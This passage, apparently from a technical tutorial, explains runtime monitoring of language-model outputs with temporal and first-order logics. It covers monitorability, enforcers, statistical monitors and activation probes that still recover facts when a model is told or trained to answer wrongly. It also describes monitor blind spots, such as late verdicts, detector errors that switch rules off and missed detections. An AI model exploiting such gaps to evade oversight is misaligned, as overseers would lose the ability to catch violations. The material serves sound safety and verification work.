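The formula X disclose ∨ G F help has an ugly prefix. If the model discloses at step 2, the verdict is "true". If it doesn't, it can satisfy the formula only by offering help infinitely often, which no finite prefix can confirm or exclude.

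The usual definition of monitorability is too broad for anyone who wants alarms. For example, F pay → F disclose says that a chatbot that ever asks for payment must disclose at some point, before or after. This formula is monitorable because the chatbot can always still disclose, at which point the monitor returns "true". But the monitor can never report a violation, because a chatbot that has asked for payment without disclosing could still disclose later.

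*Adventures in Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) uses a definition closer to what an alarm requires. Under its "partial" monitorability, a monitor must never be wrong and must reach a verdict on either all violations or all satisfactions. On infinite traces, only safety and guarantee properties meet this definition. Complete monitorability, the strong class in the table, requires verdicts on both. The paper describes a trade-off in which the more one expects of a monitor, the fewer specifications it can handle. For a company that wants to stop harmful output, the useful test is whether its rule is a safety property.

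The definitions also differ in whether combining formulas preserves the property. Amjad and colleagues prove that applying "and", "or" and "not" to monitorable formulas always gives a monitorable formula. Weak monitorability is not always preserved. For example, X disclose ∨ G F help and X ¬disclose ∨ G F help are each weakly monitorable, but joining them with "and" gives a formula equivalent to G F help, on which no monitor ever reaches a verdict.

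Chen and colleagues refine the usual definition by recording which verdicts remain possible. A monitorable formula may allow only "true", only "false", or both. They built a tool, Monic, that computes the answer, and ran it on 97 formulas from the collection of software specifications that Bauer and colleagues had used:

| Result | Formulas |
|---|---|
| Monitorable, only "false" possible | 40 |
| Monitorable, both verdicts possible | 9 |
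| Monitorable, only "true" possible | 6 |
| Not monitorable | 42 |

Bauer and colleagues had counted 43 formulas as not monitorable, so the two counts differ on one formula. By either count, more than two in five of the formulas are not monitorable. Engineers wrote them for ordinary software, so the share among safety policies for language models may be different.

The extra detail can also expose mistakes in a rule. Suppose someone writes G(¬pay W disclose) where the company meant ¬pay W disclose. Both formulas are monitorable, but the extra G requires a disclosure in the same step as every payment request. The head injury reply satisfies the intended rule but breaks the mistaken one at step 7. Monic would report "both verdicts possible" for the intended formula and "only false" for the mistaken one, so the rule's author could catch the mistake before running any chatbot.

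### Six rules for the chatbot

Here is how six possible rules come out, with one token per step.

| Rule | Class | Possible verdicts | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬(danger ∧ pay) | safety | false | One token with both breaks the rule for good, and such a token could always come next. |
| F help | guarantee, liveness | true | One offer of help satisfies the rule, and it could always still come. |
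| ¬pay W disclose | safety | true, false | A disclosure makes it true. A payment request without a disclosure at or before that token makes it false. |
| G(danger → F help) | liveness | none | Help could always still come, and so could new danger without help. |
| G(danger → help within 50 tokens) | safety | false | Danger followed by 50 tokens without help breaks the rule, and this could always still happen. |
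| G F disclose | liveness | none | After any prefix, the model could disclose forever or never again. |

If the model neither discloses nor asks for payment, ¬pay W disclose stays undecided forever even though the trace satisfies it. This is harmless for an alarm, since for a safety property "undecided" means no violation has happened yet.

The verdict on G(danger → F help) is "undecided" after every prefix u, because u has one continuation that satisfies the formula and another that violates it. If help is true at every step after u, then every danger, whether in u or later, has help at or after it, so the formula holds. If instead danger is true at the next step and help is false from that step on, then that danger has no help at or after it, so the formula fails.

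Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property, which means that every violation has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. Let "help within 50 tokens" mean that help is true at the same token as danger or at one of the next 50. If a trace violates the rule, then danger is true at some step i and help is false at every step from i to i + 50. The prefix that ends at step i + 50 contains the whole failure, so no continuation can repair it.

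The rule with the deadline is stricter than the original. If the limit is 50 tokens, a model that offers help 51 tokens after the danger has broken the rule, although the user may be no worse off. Someone has to choose the limit, and logic doesn't determine whether it should be 50 tokens or 500.

Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, prove a general version of this result for a logic in which operators can carry time limits. Their test needs only the written formula:

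1. Write the formula with "not", "and" and "until" as its only operators, apart from "next".
2. Ignore every "next" and every "until" that has a finite time limit.
3. For each remaining "until", count the negations that apply to it.
4. If every count is odd, a monitor can detect all violations. If every count is even, it can detect all satisfactions. If no "until" remains, it can detect both.

G(danger → F help) becomes ¬(true U (danger ∧ ¬(true U help))). The outer "until" is under one negation and the inner one is under two, so the formula fails both conditions. If help has a deadline, step 2 removes the inner "until" and leaves only the outer one, under its single negation. A monitor can then detect every violation, and the number of nested operators makes no difference.

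The test can miss monitorable formulas, and Amara and colleagues do not claim that it catches them all. The disclosure rule fails the test when written as (¬pay U disclose) ∨ G ¬pay, because one "until" has an even count and another has an odd count. It passes when written as the equivalent formula ¬(¬disclose U (pay ∧ ¬disclose)).

All of these results carry over to thresholded detectors if any of the 16 subsets of the chatbot's propositions can occur at any step, as the proofs assume. If two probes could never fire on the same activation, say because their weights point in opposite directions and their thresholds are high, some subsets would be impossible. If danger and pay were such a pair, G ¬(danger ∧ pay) would be true from the start and would not need monitoring.

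### What changes when the text ends

The theory assumes infinite traces, but software that serves a language model normally stops it after a maximum number of tokens. LTLf gives every formula a value after the last token, so a monitor can detect every violation and every satisfaction from a finite prefix. Formally, all the classes become the same, and every rule is strongly monitorable.

The verdict may come very late. Suppose the reply has reached token 3,999 and G(danger → F help) is still open. The reply satisfies the rule if the help detector fires on the last token, and violates it if the danger detector fires and the help detector doesn't. The same two endings are possible from every earlier token, so the monitor cannot reach a verdict until the reply is over. If danger appears at token 200 and help never comes, the alarm may not come until token 4,000, which is 38 seconds later for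 a model that writes 100 tokens a second. With the 50-token deadline, the alarm comes at token 250, half a second after the danger, whatever N is. The infinite-trace theory is therefore still useful for short texts, because it separates rules whose violations show up at a time independent of the length limit from rules whose verdict may not come until the end.

Some rules also change their meaning on a finished reply. G F disclose, like the formula about the flashing light, then depends only on whether the last token sets off the disclosure detector. The monitor can give a verdict, but hardly anyone who writes "the model must keep reminding the user that it is an AI" means that.

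Deadlines have a similar problem near the end of a text. If danger appears at token 3,980, the reply ends before the 50 tokens have passed. This violates the rule if the rule uses the ordinary "next" operator and satisfies it if the rule uses "weak next", so the company must decide which result it wants.

A length limit is one example of a more general method, which is to assume that only some executions are possible. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) describes a monitor that takes a set of possible executions and ignores all others when it computes a verdict. In one example with incomplete observations, the monitor can reach the verdict "true" at time 16, while without the assumption it could not reach any verdict. But an assumption about behaviour can be wrong, and the observed prefix may then contradict it. The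 length limit is unusually safe because the serving software enforces it. An assumption that the model always offers help soon after danger would be much less safe, and it would make the monitor ignore the failure it is meant to catch.

Assumptions about the system can make a monitor unnecessary. If the software itself inserted a disclosure after every 200 tokens, G F disclose would be true of every infinite trace the system could produce, so the verdict would be "true" before the first token.

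A trace that might end at any moment is harder to monitor than one known to continue. Aceto and colleagues show that if traces can be finite or infinite, the only completely monitorable properties are the one that every trace satisfies and the one that no trace satisfies. The empty trace might be the complete run, so a complete monitor must give a verdict on it. Since verdicts are final, the same verdict then applies to every other trace.

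The end-of-text token removes this difficulty because it tells the monitor that the reply is over. A rule can refer to it directly. Let "end" be a proposition that becomes true when generation stops, whether the model produced the token or the length limit cut it off. The formula

G(danger → (¬end W help))

says that after danger the reply must not end before the model has offered help. This is a safety property, with no deadline in tokens and no assumption about N. A violation shows at the moment when "end" becomes true while the model still owes the user help. The past-time monitor needs only the bit "owed", which it updates at every token anyway, and a check of that bit at the end.

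### Decidable, and decided in time to act

Even a correct verdict of "false" at the earliest possible step can be too late, because the violation has already happened. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, distinguishes monitors that detect violations from enforcers, which try to anticipate and counter bad behaviour. An enforcer sits between the system and the outside world, where it can suppress or insert actions. Cassar cites two standard requirements for enforcers. They should be sound, meaning that they always enforce the property, and transparent, meaning that they interfere only when necessary.

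Suppression suits rules such as G ¬(danger ∧ pay). The detectors read the activation at a token after the model has chosen that token, so the software must hold each token back until the detectors have run. The user then never sees the offending token. Suppressing a single token may still be too little in practice, because a pay detector might fire only at "card details", when the user has already read "please enter your". Software that holds back whole sentences can delete the entire request, but this slows the reply.

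Suppression cannot fix a missing offer of help. The violation is final once 50 tokens have passed since the danger, so an enforcer has to insert an offer before then, while the verdict is still "undecided". It can use the monitor's counter to time this, for example by adding the number of an ambulance service at token 40. But the model might have offered help by itself at token 45, in which case the enforcer has interfered with a reply that would have satisfied the rule. Waiting until the last possible token avoids some of this interference but leaves less room for a complete offer. The rule about "end" is easier to enforce, since the enforcer can refuse to end the reply and have the model continue.

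Whether an alarm comes in time thus depends on how soon the user sees the text. If the software shows the reply only when it is complete, a verdict at the last token is early enough for all six rules. In a live chat that displays each token as soon as it is generated, even the verdict on a safety property may come one token too late.

### Attempts to get more verdicts

Several groups have tried to make monitors report more than "undecided" for formulas such as G F disclose. Chen and colleagues divide "undecided" into four cases, depending on whether only "true", only "false", both or neither can still follow. The monitor identifies the case by checking which verdicts are still reachable in its automaton, which requires no assumptions about the system. When neither verdict is reachable, the software can switch the monitor off to save computation. Neither is reachable for G F disclose from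 the start, so the method shows that the monitor will never reach a verdict on this formula but provides no other way to decide it.

Mascle, Neider and colleagues (2018), in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, instead let the monitor answer weaker questions. They use robust LTL, a logic with five truth values that reflect how badly a trace violates a formula. Each value consists of four bits. For a formula G s, where s is a single proposition, the bits stand for these statements:

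| Bit | Statement | LTL formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s is always true | G s |
| 2 | s is always true from some step on | F G s |
| 3 | s is true infinitely often | G F s |
| 4 | s is true at least once | F s |

The monitor outputs each bit as 1, 0 or "?". Mascle and colleagues give the example of a drone that should always fly stably but takes off in strong wind. The output is 0??? while the drone is unstable and 0??1 once it has stabilised, whereas an ordinary LTL monitor would keep outputting "false".

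A formula is monitorable in this logic if, after every prefix, at least one bit can still become 0 or 1. By this standard, all 97 formulas in the collection are monitorable, compared with 55.7% under ordinary LTL. For 76 of them, the robust monitor also has more distinct outputs than the LTL monitor. The robust monitors are on average about 1.5 times as large as the LTL ones, and none has more than eight states.

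The increase from 55.7% to 100% looks less impressive for the chatbot's rules, because the last bit doesn't show what the rule's author wanted to know. For G F disclose, the monitor can determine only that bit, which indicates that the model has disclosed at least once. For G(danger → F help), the last bit becomes 1 at the first step without danger, where "if danger, then help" is trivially true. In the head injury reply, this happens at "Thank you for writing."

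A robust LTL monitor for G ¬pay also cannot tell a single misfire of the pay detector from a steady stream of payment requests. Bits 2 and 3 would make this distinction, but no finite prefix determines them, so the output is 0??1 in both cases, as long as at least one token came without a payment request. The results also depend on how someone writes the rule. The monitor outputs ???? at every step for ¬G F s, although G F s counts as monitorable.

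The most ambitious attempt replaces certainty with statistics. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, describes a monitor that gives a verdict even on formulas like G(danger → F help), together with a measure of confidence. It applies to a system that behaves like a Markov chain, which moves between states at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The monitor does not know the chain. It works as follows:

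1. It records every state of the system and pairs it with the current state of an automaton for the formula.
2. From the number of times it has seen each transition, it estimates the chain most likely to have produced the trace.
3. It finds the group of states in which this estimated chain would circulate forever. There is always exactly one such group.
4. It checks whether a run that visits every state in the group infinitely often satisfies the formula. The probability is always either 0 or 1, and the verdict is "false" or "true" accordingly.

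If the latest state has not occurred before, the monitor has no evidence about what follows it, so it outputs "?" unless the prefix already settles the formula regardless of what comes next.

The confidence depends on a number p, which must be a known lower bound on the probability of every transition that can occur. It is

(1 / (1 − p))^m

where m is the smallest number of times that the trace has left any state in the group. Imagine a simple machine that cycles through "waiting", "danger" and "help". The verdict on G(danger → F help) is "true". If p is 0.1 and the machine has gone through the cycle 50 times, the confidence is (1/0.9)^50, or about 194. This means that the estimated chain makes the observations at least 194 times as likely as any chain in which the verdict might be wrong. It does not mean that the verdict is right with a probability of 193 in 194. Fischer proves that the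 verdict is eventually correct and that the confidence grows without limit, both with probability 1, but the proof gives no time by which this must have happened.

A language model seems at first to meet the conditions. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) shows that a language model's text generation is equivalent to a Markov chain with finitely many states, as Fischer's theorem requires. Each state is the text that the model can currently take into account, and the software that serves the model can see this text. Llama-3-8B, for example, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a context window of 8,192 tokens, so there are roughly 10^41,800 possible full windows.

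But states don't recur while a reply is growing within the context window, because each new token makes the text longer. Fischer's monitor would therefore output "?" at every token for any rule still open. Once the text fills the window, a state recurs only if all 8,192 tokens in it recur exactly, which in practice means the model is stuck in a loop.

The lower bound p on probabilities is also a problem, because a language model gives every token in its vocabulary some positive probability, often a tiny one. If p were one in a billion and the trace had left each state 1,000 times, the confidence would be about 1.000001, barely above the minimum of 1. The serving software could raise p by discarding all tokens below a fixed probability, but this would not fix the lack of repetition. In a conversation, the text also includes the user's messages, which no fixed chain generates.

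The 16 subsets of detector outputs do recur, but they do not form a Markov chain, because what comes next depends on earlier text that the subset leaves out, as steps 1 and 6 of the head injury reply showed. If a company used these subsets as states, the formula would still produce a confidence that rises with every repetition, but Fischer's proof would not support it. Sampling possible continuations from the model can predict violations without repeated states, though it yields estimates rather than proofs.

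## First-order constraints about particular people and objects

The proposition pay is true whenever the model asks anyone for payment, which is too coarse for some rules. Suppose the company also runs an agent that writes to customers with unpaid bills, and it wants the agent never to ask for payment from a person it has threatened. Using only threat and pay, the closest formula is G(threat → G ¬pay), which forbids the agent from asking anyone for payment once it has threatened someone. If the agent threatens Ana and then sends Ben an ordinary bill, the monitor raises an alarm over Ben's bill.

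With a short, fixed list of customers, the company could define propositions for each one, such as threat-Ana and pay-Ana, and write a copy of the rule for every name. This fails when the agent writes to somebody who is not on the list.

### A variable for the person

First-order temporal logic gives propositions arguments and adds variables that range over objects. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013), in *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, define a version called LTL^FO, in which each step of the trace is a finite set of statements such as threat(Ana). The rule becomes

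G ∀x:threat. G ¬pay(x)

The part "∀x:threat" means "for every x such that threat(x) is true at this step". So whenever the agent threatens a person x, it must not ask x for payment at that step or any later one.

Here is a short trace with one message per step:

| Step | The agent writes | True statements | People threatened so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, your bill is two months overdue. | none | none |
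| 2 | Ana, reply today or I will call your employer. | threat(Ana) | Ana |
| 3 | Ben, please pay the $40 on your account. | pay(Ben) | Ana |
| 4 | Ben, thank you for your quick reply. | none | Ana |
| 5 | Ana, please pay $90 by Friday. | pay(Ana) | Ana |

The first-order rule fails at step 5. The propositional formula already fails at step 3, and because that verdict is final, its monitor cannot separately report the real violation at step 5.

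Formula progression works as before, except that the obligations now contain names. If R is the rule, then after step 2 the rest of the trace must satisfy G ¬pay(Ana) ∧ R. Ben's bill leaves this formula unchanged, and Ana's turns it into "false".

The rule also has a past-time version, G ∀x:pay. ¬once threat(x). In the propositional case, the monitor stored one bit for "once threat". Now it stores the set of people for whom "once threat(x)" is true, shown in the last column of the table. At each step it adds anyone newly threatened, then checks whether the agent is asking anyone in the set for payment.

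The quantifier covers only objects that appear at the current step, so the monitor never has to try every possible name. This restriction also makes some policies impossible to write, such as one about all phone numbers that are *not* in a contact list. A formula can still use predicates that a program computes rather than reads from the trace. In an example from Bauer and colleagues, G ∀x:sms. contact(x) forbids an Android app to send text messages to numbers outside the user's contacts. The trace supplies sms, and a database query supplies contact. Similarly, G ∀x:pay. adult(x) could combine a payment detector with the company's customer records.

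### Why no monitor is complete for the whole logic

A complete monitor returns "undecided" only when some continuations of the prefix satisfy the formula and others violate it. The automaton construction produces such a monitor for any propositional formula, but Bauer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always give the exact verdict for LTL^FO formulas.

The proof uses Post's correspondence problem. Given a list of pairs of strings, the problem is to decide whether some sequence of those pairs, with repeats allowed, gives the same string when the first strings are joined as when the second strings are. For the pairs (0, 01) and (11, 1), the answer is yes, because taking them in that order gives 011 both ways. No algorithm answers correctly for every list.

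Now fix a list. Let write(s) mean that the string s appears at a step, and let match(s) mean that s is a solution for the list, as 011 is above. A program can check match(s) for any particular string by trying every way of cutting it up. Consider the formula

X ∃s:write. match(s)

which requires a solution to appear at the next step. After the first step, the correct verdict is "false" exactly when the list has no solution. A complete monitor would therefore solve Post's problem, which is impossible.

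The difficulty lies in reasoning about continuations. Evaluating a first-order formula on a finished trace is still decidable, though harder than in the propositional case:

| Question | LTL | LTL^FO |
|---|---|---|
| Does this finished trace satisfy the formula? | solvable in roughly the formula's length times the trace's length | PSPACE-complete |
| Does this prefix already settle the formula? | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

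No finite prefix can settle G F disclose. A prefix may settle a first-order formula, but no general algorithm can detect every case in which it does.

The theorem is also less limiting than it sounds, because it concerns a single algorithm for all formulas, and a particular formula can still have a complete monitor. The rule about threats has one, which stores the set of threatened people. It returns "false" at the first forbidden request and never needs to return "true", because the agent could always threaten someone new and then ask for money.

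### What the incomplete monitor still delivers

Bauer and colleagues also built a monitor for the full logic. The monitor is sound, meaning its "true" and "false" verdicts are always correct, but it may return "undecided" when a complete monitor would return "true" or "false".

The construction uses an automaton called a spawning automaton. At the top level, it is an ordinary Büchi automaton that treats each quantified part of the formula as a single proposition. Whenever it reads a step, it starts a smaller monitor for each object that the quantifier covers. With "for every x", all the smaller monitors must succeed, while with "there is an x", one is enough. For the rule about threats, the automaton starts a monitor for G ¬pay(Ana) at step 2. That monitor returns "false" at step 5, so the whole formula fails.

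Like any monitor that combines separate verdicts, this one can miss a conflict between constraints. Suppose one constraint requires the agent to eventually apologise to anyone it threatens, and another forbids it from ever apologising to them. Once it has threatened Ana, the correct verdict is "false", because the agent can't satisfy both constraints. But if the agent never apologises, the monitors for F apologise(Ana) and G ¬apologise(Ana) both stay undecided, so the combined monitor never detects the conflict.

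Bauer and colleagues ran each test formula on five random traces of 100 steps and compared the automaton monitors with formula progression. For one formula, progression added a redundant copy of an obligation at nearly every step, while the automaton monitor stayed about the same size. For others, the automaton monitor was smaller by a fairly steady factor, and for another, both monitors kept growing.

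### Restrictions that make monitoring practical

Working tools mostly avoid the undecidable question by evaluating the formula on the steps seen so far instead of reasoning about every continuation. This works for the past-time rule about threats, since the first forbidden request appears in those steps. But for formulas like the lawyers' two rules, the tools can't detect a violation that is already certain but has not yet happened.

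MonPoly is one of the best-known tools. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) assumes that each predicate is true of only finitely many objects at each step, so that the monitor can store it as a table. This limits the use of "not". The set of people whom the agent has not threatened includes everyone it has never mentioned, so it can't be stored as a table. But the monitor can compute the set of people whom the agent is now asking for payment and has not threatened, by taking the finite payment table and removing the people it has threatened. MonPoly also accepts operators that refer to future steps, provided they have a time limit.

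DejaVu, described in Havelund, Peled and Ulus's *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, instead stores sets of data as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are graphs of yes/no questions about the bits of a number. Suppose the monitor numbers names as they appear, with 00 for Ana, 01 for Ben and 10 for Cal, and reserves 11 for every name that has not appeared yet. The set {Ana, Cal} contains exactly the numbers whose last bit is 0, so its diagram needs only one question. Swapping the diagram's yes and no answers gives the set of everyone else, including all the unseen names.

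Negation takes little computation with the diagrams, which is one reason *DejaVu* gives for using them. Another is that the past-time update is almost the same as in the propositional monitor, except that it intersects and merges sets instead of combining bits with "and" and "or".

First-order constraints are harder to monitor when they include time limits. *Reelay* uses the same algorithm as DejaVu for formulas without time limits, but a different one for formulas with them. In a comparison on two benchmarks with time limits, DejaVu timed out on both. Larger time limits slowed Reelay too, but much less.

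### When memory has to grow

A first-order monitor, unlike a propositional one, may have to store more data values as the trace gets longer (*Efficient runtime verification of first order temporal properties*).

Any monitor for the rule about threats needs at least n bits of memory for n customers, whatever data structure it uses. If two sets of threatened customers differ, at least one person belongs to only one of them, and a payment request to that person breaks the rule in one case but not in the other. The monitor must therefore be in a different state for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets.

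Other rules need less memory. The monitor stores nothing for G ∀x:pay. adult(x), because it can check each step separately. If the company lifts the ban on payment requests once the agent has apologised, the monitor can delete Ana's name after the apology, because the rule then applies to her as it would to somebody the agent never threatened. *BDDs on the run* describes an automatic method for deleting values that can no longer affect the verdict. If the ban expires after 30 days, the monitor only has to keep the names of people threatened in the last 30 days.

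Bauer and colleagues left open whether an algorithm can determine in advance which formulas need growing memory. The question hardly matters within a single conversation, since even a long one involves few people, but it matters for an agent that writes to millions of customers over several years.

### Data-aware rules that look ahead

Gianola, Montali and Winkler (2026), in *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties*, also take on the harder task of reasoning about continuations, for finite traces with numbers and database entries. Their example is an agent that shops for a concert ticket and must always keep the cheapest offer bookmarked. Suppose its owner also requires it to end up with ticket t123, which costs €100. Once the agent bookmarks a ticket for less than €100, it can no longer satisfy both requirements. Their monitor can report this immediately, while a monitor that checks only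 the past might not report it until the end of the trace.

The method uses an automaton to track the order of events and a solver to check whether the constraints on the data can still be satisfied. The general problem is undecidable even with simple arithmetic, so Gianola and colleagues identify classes of formulas for which the method always gives an answer, some of which combine linear arithmetic with database lookups. Gianola and colleagues also assume that facts about an object stay fixed, so a ticket's price can't change between events. In MonPoly and DejaVu, by contrast, predicates describe events and can change at every step.

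Suppose the debt-collecting agent must never increase the amount it demands from a customer and must end at $50. The monitor could raise an alarm as soon as the agent asks for $40, because the demand could then reach $50 only by rising. But the formulas the monitor can check contain no quantifiers and compare a variable only with its value at the previous step, so they suit a rule about the latest demand better than a rule about everyone the agent has ever threatened.

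### Predicates from activations

These tools all require a trace that already contains statements like threat(Ana), but a threat probe produces only a score for each token, without a name.

Con_spec, an earlier language for writing first-order rules over concept scores, did not need names for particular people or objects. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues designed it for image classifiers in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024). Its main predicate, >(x, wheels, ears), means that the concept "wheels" is stronger than "ears" in image x. A rule might require this to hold for every image that the classifier labels as a truck. In a case study with ten classes and 18 concepts, they derived 522 such comparisons from labelled images. They then used a constraint solver to check rules over whole regions of the classifier's activations, which took at most a few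 seconds per rule.

Comparing two concepts avoids having to choose a threshold, and a language model monitor could do the same, for instance by requiring "threat" to score higher than "joke". But Con_spec has no temporal operators, and its only variable, x, stands for a whole image. If an image shows two dogs, no formula can refer to just one of them. For text, x would stand for a passage or a step, so Con_spec could not express the rule about Ana.

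Detectors for particular objects go back at least to *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), which found that linear probes could read the current properties and relations of objects from the older models BART and T5. In one task, the text described the contents of several beakers and then a series of changes to them. The probe for a beaker read the activations at the words that first described it. This works because the encoders of BART and T5 process text in both directions, so changes described later can affect the activations at earlier words. In a chatbot's model, later text doesn't change the activations at earlier words, so the same probe would only show the beaker's original contents.

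### Propositional probes

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes the closest thing to a detector for threat(x). Its method extracts WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from a text such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." The paper tests the method on Tulu-2-13b, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation.

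The method first finds the concepts with four probes, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe has one direction for every value on its list. This direction is the average activation for that value minus the average over all values. At each token, the probe outputs the value whose direction best matches the activation, or no value if every match falls below a threshold.

The next step is to match each occupation to a person. The method relies on an earlier finding that an activation is roughly the sum of two parts, one for the word's content and one that marks what it goes with. If Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, the activations for "Greg" and "nurse" have matching markers, and those for "Laura" and "physicist" have a different matching pair. For each country, occupation or food, the method compares its marker with that of every name in the text and picks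 the best match.

To do this, Feng and colleagues had to find out where in the activation the markers are:

1. Take a text with two people and two countries, and move the markers to their midpoint. The model can no longer tell who lives where, so its answers are coin flips.
2. Add a small change x to one name's activation and a small change y to its country's activation, with the opposite changes for the other pair.
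3. Measure how far this raises the probability of the right answer, averaged over questions about both people. It rises only if x and y match as markers.
4. From the second derivatives of this probability with respect to x and y, compute which directions matter most.

The top 50 directions were enough to carry the markers. When the researchers swapped two people's activations along only these directions, the model's answers about the two people swapped too.

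Each test text gave two people a country, an occupation and a food, for a total of six propositions. The researchers trained the probes on simple templates and tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they also asked the model about each fact directly. In the table, "overlap" is the number of propositions in both the extracted set and the correct set, divided by the number in either.

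| Text | Probes: all six right | Asking: all six right | Probes: overlap | Asking: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Stories, after "Always answer the opposite." | 55% | 4% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer them wrongly | 9% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 |

The last two rows are the best argument for reading activations. Instructing the model to answer the opposite made its answers far less accurate but left the probes' accuracy unchanged. Training the model to give wrong answers lowered the probes' accuracy too, but much less than it lowered the accuracy of the answers.

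The 55% on stories seems low for a monitor, and much of the loss comes from ordinary concept detection. The name, food, country and occupation probes found exactly the right values in 99%, 85%, 92% and 88% of the stories. If their errors were independent, all four would be right in about 68% of stories, and matching values to people would succeed completely in about four out of five of those. Better concept probes might therefore help more than a better matching method.

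Rules about people face some limits. With three people in the text, the markers of the second and third were hard to tell apart, and Feng and colleagues say the method may be too noisy for more than two people. The name probe can choose only from a fixed list, so the problem with unlisted customers returns.

The method's most serious limit is that it doesn't detect the relation. It reports LivesIn(Carol, Italy) whenever it matches Carol with Italy, because LivesIn is the only predicate that takes a country. A story in which Carol refuses to visit Italy could produce the same proposition. Similarly, matching the word "threat" with Ana would not show whether she made the threat or received it. Feng and colleagues leave such roles to future work. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) may help, since it reports a small set of directions that represent both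 which entity and which relation a text is about.

### Whether the model keeps its own record

If a model kept an up-to-date record of who has been threatened, a probe could read it at any token and the monitor would not need its own memory. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep such records, using boxes instead of people. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, then adds, removes or moves some objects, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

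The researchers trained two sets of probes on the activation at that last word, mainly in CodeLlama-13B. The global probes predicted the location of each of 100 possible objects, either one of the seven boxes or "not present". The local probes predicted only whether each object was in the box the sentence was about. For objects mentioned in the text, the global probes stayed below 30% accuracy (guessing gives about 12%). The local probes reached nearly 90% (guessing gives about 50%).

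So the model seems to collect the facts about Box 1 when queried about Box 1, rather than carry a full list of contents from word to word. It also marks a removed object as removed regardless of which box it was in. Tang and colleagues predicted from this that "Remove the hat from Box 0" would make the model omit a hat in Box 3. This happened in 84% of cases for CodeLlama-13B and 49% for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. When an object was removed and later put into another box, the smaller model omitted it in 62% of cases and the larger one in 1%.

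This is a reason to detect *events* and use the logic to keep track of what has already happened. A past-time monitor already stores the set of threatened people, so it needs threat(Ana) only at the moment of the threat. The same experiments give some evidence that events with two arguments can be detected. Within the phrase that described a change, a probe predicted with high accuracy whether a particular object was now in a particular box or had been removed from it. However, the model was reading template sentences, and nobody has shown that the same works for threats in text that a model is writing.

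### Which constraints current detectors could support

| Rule | What the detectors must supply | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask a person you have threatened for payment | threat(x) and pay(x), with the right person each time | plausible for two people from a known list, doubtful for more |
| Never ask a minor for payment | pay(x), plus a lookup of x's age | the same, with only one detector to get right |
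| Never tell one customer what another said in confidence | who said what, and who is hearing it | out of reach for propositional probes, which don't detect roles |
| Never demand more than a customer owes | the customer and the amount | easier to take from the text and the accounts |

Under the first rule, a wrong match causes errors at later steps. If the detector attaches the threat at step 2 to Ben, the monitor stores Ben's name, raises a false alarm at step 3 and misses the real violation at step 5.

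The safest course for now is to get the names from outside the activations. Agent-C, a system that checks first-order rules over an agent's tool calls, can read the arguments from the calls. Similarly, the debt collection agent has to address every message to somebody, so software could take x from the address and use the activations only to detect whether the message contains a threat. This method doesn't require matching markers and works for any number of customers, but it would record the wrong person if a message to Ben threatened Ana.

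## Proofs about monitoring with unreliable detectors

The proofs so far take the trace of detector outputs as given. They show that a monitor's verdicts are correct for those outputs, and for the concepts only if the detectors are right.

Since verdicts are final, a pay detector that fires on "I will never ask for your card number" makes G ¬pay permanently false. A help detector that fires on "I can't help with that" makes F help permanently true, even if the model never offers any help. The second error is more likely to go unnoticed, because only an alarm gives someone a reason to reread the sentence.

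For the rule ¬pay W disclose, a false payment detection before the disclosure causes a permanent false alarm. A false disclosure detection before the first payment request switches the rule off, so the monitor can miss a real violation.

Missed detections are sometimes less harmful. If the pay detector misses a request, G ¬pay stays undecided, and a second request can still set off the alarm. But the reply about the head injury contains only one request, at step 7, so if the detector misses it, the violation goes undetected.

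### Four ways to distort a trace

In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer study monitors that receive a distorted copy of the trace. For example, messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and drones drop some of their telemetry. The framework has four basic distortions, each of which changes one place in a prefix. The last column gives each distortion's counterpart for a monitor that reads concept detectors.

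| Distortion | Steps a, b, c become | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | a, b, b, c | the software delivers one token's labels twice |
| Loss | a, c | a slow probe skips a token |
| Reordering | a, c, b | probes running in parallel finish in the wrong order |
| Corruption | a, x, c | a detector fires wrongly or misses a concept |

A corruption replaces the whole subset of propositions at a step, so if the danger and pay detectors are both wrong at the same token, that counts as one corruption.

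Enough repetition, loss and corruption can turn any non-empty prefix into any other, so a monitor can't conclude anything useful from a distorted trace unless something limits the distortions.

Repetition and reordering are easy to undo when the steps are tokens, because every token has a position in the text. The software can sort the labels by position, delete duplicates and find gaps. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) handles late and lost messages similarly, using numbers that let the monitor work out whether an interval contained no action. It assumes that nobody has tampered with the messages, which a cryptographic hash can check. A hash cannot catch a detector error, because the label was already wrong when the software computed the hash, so corruption remains the hard case.

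### Which verdicts survive a distortion

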